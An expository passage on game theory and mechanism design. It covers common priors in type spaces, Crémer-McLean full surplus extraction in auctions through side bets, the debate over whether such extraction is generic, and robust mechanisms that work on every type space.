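Suppose the true state is L1. Player 1 values the asset at 4/3. She is certain that player 2 values it at 5/3, because he does so in every state she considers possible (L1, L2 and H1). Player 2 is likewise certain of player 1's valuation. Both want to trade at 3/2, and each is certain that the other does. But player 1 thinks the state may be L2. In L2, player 2 would think the state may be H3, and in H3, player 1 would know that the asset is worth 2 and refuse to sell. The gains from trade are therefore not common belief. With more copies, this doubt first appears at a higher order of belief.

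Up to any finite order, an unexplained difference in opinion thus looks like a difference in information. The hierarchies consistent with a common prior are therefore dense in the universal type space, at least if Θ is compact. Lipman warns that this doesn't make the other hierarchies unimportant, since players whose beliefs are close in this sense can behave very differently. In countable models, his result also needs a condition limiting how differently the players' probabilities can shrink towards zero.

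### How common are common priors?

In a 2012 paper, Hellman and Samet fix the states and which states each player can tell apart, then ask how many of the possible beliefs come from a common prior. In finite models, either all of them do or very few do.

Suppose there are four states in a row. Player 1 knows only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Player 2 can identify each end state but cannot tell the middle two apart. Suppose also that player 1 considers the first state twice as likely as the second, player 2 considers the third three times as likely as the second, and player 1 considers the third and fourth equally likely. The weights 2, 1, 3 and 3 match these ratios, and dividing them by 9 gives a common prior. Any other ratios would also give a common prior, because each one only fixes the weight of the next state relative to the one before it.

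In Gul's example, by contrast, the states form a loop, so the last ratio has to agree with the others. Hellman and Samet call an arrangement like the row of four states tight, because giving either player more information would also increase what is common knowledge. If no smaller part of the model is belief-closed, a two-player arrangement is tight when the players' groups of indistinguishable states add up to one more than the number of states. The row has 2 + 3 = 5 groups and 4 states, but Gul's example has 4 groups for its 4 states.

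In a finite model that is not tight, the set of beliefs that come from a common prior is nowhere dense, and slight changes to the players' beliefs almost always leave them without one. The two-signal table is not tight, because it has eight states but only four groups. Suppose player 1 thinks each signal is right 80 percent of the time, player 2 thinks 81 percent, and this is common belief. Given that both signals are high, player 1 considers state 1 sixteen times as likely as state 0, but player 2 considers it about eighteen times as likely, so they have no common prior. By contrast, an e-mail exchange that must stop after a fixed number of messages is tight, so the players' beliefs come from a common prior even if they disagree about how often messages get lost.

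This is consistent with Lipman's result, because he can add as many states as he needs, while Hellman and Samet keep the model fixed.

### Which results need the universal type space

An analyst can check for acceptable bets, take repeated expectations, or count groups of states in a single finite type space, without using the universal one. But the answers may depend on the labels in that type space as well as on the players' hierarchies. Suppose each player sees the result of her own coin toss, which tells her nothing about the state of nature. Player 1 thinks the coins match with probability 0.9, and player 2 thinks they match with probability 0.1. Both would accept a bet on whether the coins match, so this type space has no common prior. But if both give each state of nature probability one half, their hierarchies are the same as those of two players who have no coins and do have a common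 prior.

To treat a common prior as a property of hierarchies, as the answer to Gul requires, the analyst must therefore use a type space without redundant types. She can obtain one by mapping each type to its hierarchy in the universal type space or, in a small model, by merging the redundant types by hand.

Lipman's main theorem matches a state in one finite model with a state in another, so it does not need the universal type space either. His density result does need that space, or an equivalent way to collect all the hierarchies and measure the distances between them.

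## Extracting bidders' surplus in auctions

A seller who does not know how much bidders value a painting usually cannot collect its full value. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so she keeps the difference. Economists call this gain an information rent because she earns it by knowing something the seller does not. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1985 and 1988 that if bidders' values are even slightly correlated, the seller can almost always take the whole rent. They assumed a fixed, finite number of types, and theorists disagree about whether the result holds in richer type spaces.

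### A bet on the other bidder

Suppose two bidders for a painting get the signals from the two-signal example, this time about whether the artist is coming into fashion. Bidders with a high signal (type h) like the artist and value the painting at 20. Those with a low signal (type ℓ) value it at 10. Type h believes the other bidder is type h with probability 0.68, and type ℓ believes this with probability 0.32.

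In a second-price auction, each bidder does best by bidding her true value, whatever the other does. Type ℓ gains nothing. Type h gains 10 if the other bidder is type ℓ and nothing otherwise, so her expected rent is 0.32 × 10 = 3.2.

Now suppose that to enter the auction, each bidder must choose one of two terms:

- She pays a flat fee of 3.2.
- She accepts a side bet, which pays her 32 if the other bidder bids low and costs her 68 if the other bids high.

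The bet is worth 0.68 × 32 − 0.32 × 68 = 0 to type ℓ, who accepts it. It is worth 0.32 × 32 − 0.68 × 68 = −36 to type h, so she pays the flat fee and loses her whole rent. Neither type can gain from a false bid, because the bet depends only on what the other bidder does. The painting still goes to a bidder with the highest value, and the seller now earns the entire surplus, 16.6 on average, compared with 13.4 from the auction alone.

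The method still works when the correlation is much weaker, but it requires larger stakes. If the signals are right only 51 percent of the time, a bidder of type h assigns probability 0.5002 to the other bidder being type h, and a bidder of the other type assigns 0.4998. To take a rent of about 5 from type h, the seller needs a bet with stakes of about 6,250.

With more types, the seller needs a separate bet for each belief. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, state Crémer and McLean's condition for finite type spaces, which is that no type of a bidder may have a belief about the other bidders that is a weighted average of the beliefs of the bidder's other types. Suppose a bidder has three types, who assign probabilities of 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68 to the other bidder being type h. Any bet's expected value to the middle type is the average of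 its expected values to the outer two, so the seller cannot design a bet on which the middle type breaks even and both others lose. But if the other bidder has enough types, one belief is an average of the others only by coincidence, so the condition almost always holds.

Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who extended the result to a continuum of types, wrote that such findings "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". If the seller can act as though she knew every bidder's valuation, bidders gain nothing from their private information, which contradicts everyday experience.

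Several explanations concern the bets. Crémer and McLean suggested that their result would fail if bidders disliked risk or could not cover large losses. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that it can fail if bidders collude, since one bidder's report determines what another pays. These explanations are most convincing when correlation is weak and the stakes are huge, and less so in the first example, where a bet one-tenth the size would have been enough.

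### When beliefs reveal values

Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, gave a different explanation, which applies even to bidders who are indifferent to risk and can pay any amount. In the example, a bidder's belief reveals her value, because everyone who gives the other bidder a 0.68 chance of being type h values the painting at 20. Neeman showed that full extraction depends on this property, which theorists now call "beliefs determine preferences".

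Suppose instead that one in ten bidders with a high signal does not like the artist. Such a bidder, called type m, has the same belief about the other bidder as type h but values the painting at only 10. Any side bet is worth the same to both types, so the seller cannot use bets to tell them apart.

To extract all the surplus, the seller must always sell to a bidder with the highest value and leave no bidder a gain. If a coin toss decides ties, type m wins with probability 0.194. Type m will take part only if she expects to pay no more than the painting is worth to her. Type h could copy m, winning as often and paying the same, and the painting is worth 10 more to her, so type h must keep a rent of at least 1.94. Deciding ties against m whenever the other bidder is type ℓ reduces this minimum to 0.34.

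The seller can remove the rest of the rent by never selling to type m, but then she makes no sale when both bidders are of that type. This happens in 0.34 percent of auctions and costs her an average of 0.034, out of a total surplus of about 16.2. Full extraction is impossible, but she can still get more than 99 percent of the surplus.

Neeman's own example, about a public good, shows that the loss can be much larger. Two people must decide whether to pay for something that is worth 0 or 1 to each of them. If their values are independent and the cost is between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme always provides the good when it is worth having, because each person tries to leave the cost to the other. If each thinks the other has the same value as herself with probability 2/3, a scheme with side bets can provide the good efficiently and extract all the gains. Neeman then adds a type with the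 low value and the high type's belief. When both people reveal that belief, their values are independent given those beliefs, and the free-riding problem returns. In his more general model, the probability of providing the good falls to zero as the number of people grows, even when providing it would be efficient.

The standard models therefore cover two extremes. With independent values, the seller can infer nothing about a bidder's value from her belief, while in Crémer and McLean's model the seller can infer it exactly. Neither model allows for a bidder whose belief gives the seller some information about her value but doesn't fully determine it.

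### The effect of mixing priors

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, ask which case is typical. They use a universal type space in which each bidder knows her own value. Apart from relabelling, bidder i's set of types is

Tᵢ ≅ Vᵢ × Δ(T₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the set of her possible values and T₋ᵢ is the set of the other bidders' types. Every belief therefore occurs with every value, so a seller who had to deal with the whole space could not infer anything about a bidder's value from her belief.

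A seller may still think that some types are more likely than others, or rule some out. Heifetz and Neeman model her view as a common prior on the universal type space. They prove that full extraction requires a prior under which bidders' beliefs reveal their values with probability one, and use an argument about mixtures to show that such priors are rare.

Suppose the seller assigns probability 0.99 to the original two-signal market and 0.01 to a market where values are independent, and the bidders know which market they are in. In the second market, both of a bidder's types have the same belief, so beliefs do not reveal values. Beliefs always reveal values in a mixture only if they do so in both of its markets, so they do not always reveal values here, however small the second market's probability.

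Heifetz and Neeman use this fact to show that the priors that allow full extraction are rare in two senses:

- They all lie in a proper face of the set of priors. An edge of a triangle is a face, because a mixture of two points lies on the edge only if both points do. Here the face is smaller than the whole set by infinitely many dimensions.
- They form a shy set, which is the counterpart of a set with zero length, area or volume. No measure spreads evenly over an infinite-dimensional space, so Heifetz and Neeman use lines instead. They choose one prior under which beliefs reveal values and one under which they do not, and draw the line through both. Every line parallel to it contains at most one prior under which beliefs reveal values.

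Because Crémer and McLean fixed the number of types, they could not have noticed this. If each bidder has two types in each of two markets, she has four types in the mixture, which is outside their class of models. Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, concludes that the two results are not comparable. He also argues that full extraction is generically impossible, but Gizatulina and Hellwig report that in 2011 Chen and Xiong found an error in his analysis.

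Heifetz and Neeman defend mixtures by arguing that a seller who could hold either of two views could also be unsure between them. This is reasonable, but under their definition of rarity even the slightest doubt counts as a failure of full extraction. In the example, the seller can still extract the full surplus in the two-signal market, so she loses at most part of the surplus in one auction out of a hundred. Heifetz and Neeman distinguish full from nearly full extraction, and conjecture that, for a small fixed shortfall, the set of priors that let the seller come that close is not shy, and neither is its complement.

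### The opposite answer from topology

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, also study priors on the universal type space, but find that priors allowing full extraction are typical. Their definition of typical is topological, so a set is typical if it contains a countable intersection of open and dense sets. They count extraction as full if the seller can get arbitrarily close to the whole expected surplus.

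The proof first shows that arbitrarily close to every prior there are priors that allow full extraction. In their *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* (2013), Chen and Xiong merge similar types to get a finite prior close to the original, much as in the finite approximations described earlier. They then change this prior slightly so that it satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition. In the example with type m, almost any small change to the joint probabilities makes m's belief slightly different from h's, so the seller can separate them with a large enough bet.

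The next step is to show that a mechanism designed for one prior also works for nearby priors. This can easily fail. As Heifetz and Neeman point out, a seller who charges exactly 2 because she thinks the bidder's value is 2 loses every bidder whose value is slightly lower. Chen and Xiong avoid the problem by reducing each participation fee a little. Under every sufficiently close prior, almost all types then still want to take part and keep almost no surplus. A few types may refuse, but they are too unlikely to cost the seller much.

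For any tolerance, then, the set of priors under which the seller can collect all but that amount of the bidders' surplus is open and dense. A prior allows full extraction in Chen and Xiong's sense exactly when it belongs to this set for every tolerance.

Both results can be true because a set can be large in one sense and tiny in the other. For example, suppose we put a short open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1, with lengths that add up to at most a tenth. We then repeat this with totals of at most a hundredth, a thousandth, and so on. Together, the intervals in each round form an open and dense set, so the numbers covered in every round are topologically typical, but their total length is zero. In Chen and Xiong's argument, finite priors correspond to the fractions, and the tolerances correspond to the shrinking intervals.

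Heifetz and Neeman had already noted that the priors under which bidders' beliefs reveal their values and the priors under which they do not are both dense. An arbitrarily small change in the seller's prior can therefore move it from one kind to the other. Adding a tiny share of bidders like m prevents full extraction, and slightly changing those bidders' beliefs makes it possible again.

Whether it is a coincidence that h and m have exactly the same beliefs depends on where beliefs come from. Gizatulina (2009), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, reports joint work with Hellwig in which a bidder forms her belief by conditioning a common prior on everything she knows, including her own value. Under most such priors, two bidders who know different things have at least slightly different beliefs. This result weakens Neeman's explanation logically, but it does little to make full extraction plausible,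 because the seller would have to know these differences precisely and bet enormous amounts on them.

Gizatulina and Hellwig point out that Chen and Xiong's proof requires the seller to be able to exclude individual bidders, which is impossible with a public good that everyone can use. The proof also concerns expected surplus over all types, so the seller may still extract little from a few of them. Gizatulina and Hellwig require nearly full extraction from every type, and still find that it is topologically typical among compact sets of types in the universal type space. Because the space of beliefs has infinitely many dimensions, small changes can move each type's belief away from every average of the other types' beliefs. Their result also holds for a stricter notion of closeness between types, which requires beliefs to be similar to the same degree at every order.

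They criticise Heifetz and Neeman for measuring rarity only within a family of models that contains every mixture of its members. They argue that such families are themselves unusual. The argument about faces also applies to the family of all finite type spaces, and the criticism is weaker there because that family is a natural one to consider.

Despite their result, Gizatulina and Hellwig agree that full extraction is unlikely in real auctions. They think this is because a seller does not know exactly how bidders' beliefs depend on their types, and that theorists should model her ignorance directly. Their explanation is more useful to an auction designer, because neither sense of "typical" measures how likely a real seller is to face a given prior.

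### Rules that work whatever the bidders believe

Robert Wilson had argued in 1987 that progress in game theory depended on "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge". Bergemann and Morris apply this idea to a planner who does not know which type space describes the players. They ask what she can achieve on every type space, and compare two requirements:

- Interim incentive compatibility means that each type does best by telling the truth, given her beliefs about the others.
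- Ex post incentive compatibility means that truth-telling would still be best for her if she learned everyone's values, provided the others also told the truth.

A mechanism that meets the ex post requirement also meets the interim one on every type space. If telling the truth is best for each possible list of the others' values, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player assigns to them.

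The converse is easiest to see when the planner has chosen a single outcome, including any payments, for each list of values. Suppose some player would want to lie if the others had particular values. We can construct a type space in which she is certain that they have those values and therefore lies, so the rule does not work on every type space.

Bergemann and Morris prove that the equivalence also holds if players' payoffs are quasilinear (money adds to or subtracts from them) and the planner can set any payments. The planner may then use different payments on each type space, as Crémer and McLean's seller does. But side bets cannot separate players who have the same belief, in which they are certain of one list of the others' values, and who differ only in their own value. The remaining payments must therefore make these players tell the truth. Collecting these payments for each player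 and each list gives an ex post mechanism.

Suppose a planner wants to give the painting to the bidder who values it less. In the two-signal market she can do this, because large enough side bets make both types willing to tell the truth. She can't do it when type m is present, because she would have to give m a better chance of winning than h. Since m and h have the same belief, they expect the same chance of winning and the same payment from any given report. If m thinks the better chance is worth the extra payment, h, who values the painting more, will think so too and claim to be m.

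When players care only about their own values, as these bidders do, ex post incentive compatibility means that truth-telling is a dominant strategy: it is best whatever the others report. A second-price auction has this property. The equivalence covers who gets the painting but not revenue, so a seller who knew she was in the two-signal market could still add the side bet and earn more.

The equivalence can fail when payments are limited. Suppose the players' payments must add up to the cost of a project (budget balance). The planner may find suitable payments for each player separately, but these may not add up to the cost. Bergemann and Morris show that in some environments of this kind the planner can succeed on every type space even though no ex post mechanism exists. The equivalence can also fail if she accepts several outcomes for the same values, because her choice among them can then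 depend on what the players believe.

Bergemann and Morris's ex post requirement makes no use of what the planner knows about beliefs, and some recent work tries to let her use partial knowledge. Zhou (2025) studies a designer who has a probability distribution for part of the players' private information but not for the rest. In an auction, for example, she may not know what bidders believe about each other. She judges each mechanism by its worst average result over all joint distributions that fit what she knows.

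### The universal space or all type spaces

Robust mechanism design does not need the universal type space. Bergemann and Morris require a rule to work on all type spaces, and very small ones are enough to show where a rule fails. A supplement to Bergemann and Morris extends some of the equivalence results to type spaces with a common prior in which each value is paired with only one belief and nobody rules out any combination of values. Such small spaces can be enough when values are independent, for example, because side bets then cannot separate a bidder's types, and the modeller can make them share a belief that puts almost all its probability on any given list of values.

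An analyst doesn't need the universal type space to see that Crémer and McLean's conclusion can fail either, since adding type m to a two-type model is enough. The dispute about typical priors does require some large collection of models. Heifetz and Neeman's result about faces holds for the collection of all finite type spaces. Their result about shy sets also needs a suitable topology. They have one on the universal space, but they do not know whether the result holds for finite type spaces considered outside that space. Chen and Xiong measure distances between priors on the universal space, but Gizatulina and Hellwig say that the argument also works with ordinary type spaces. The participation fees in their mechanisms depend only on the other bidders' values, so the seller never has to ask about higher-order beliefs.

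"All type spaces" also includes cases that a universal space built only from values leaves out. In her thesis, Gizatulina describes an outcome rule that a planner cannot implement when types contain only values and belief hierarchies. The planner can implement it if the players have the same values and hierarchies but also have signals, because the mechanism can require them to report those signals. Ely and Pęski found the same problem with redundant types. Their larger universal space records more of this information, and Heifetz and Neeman's argument about faces applies there too.
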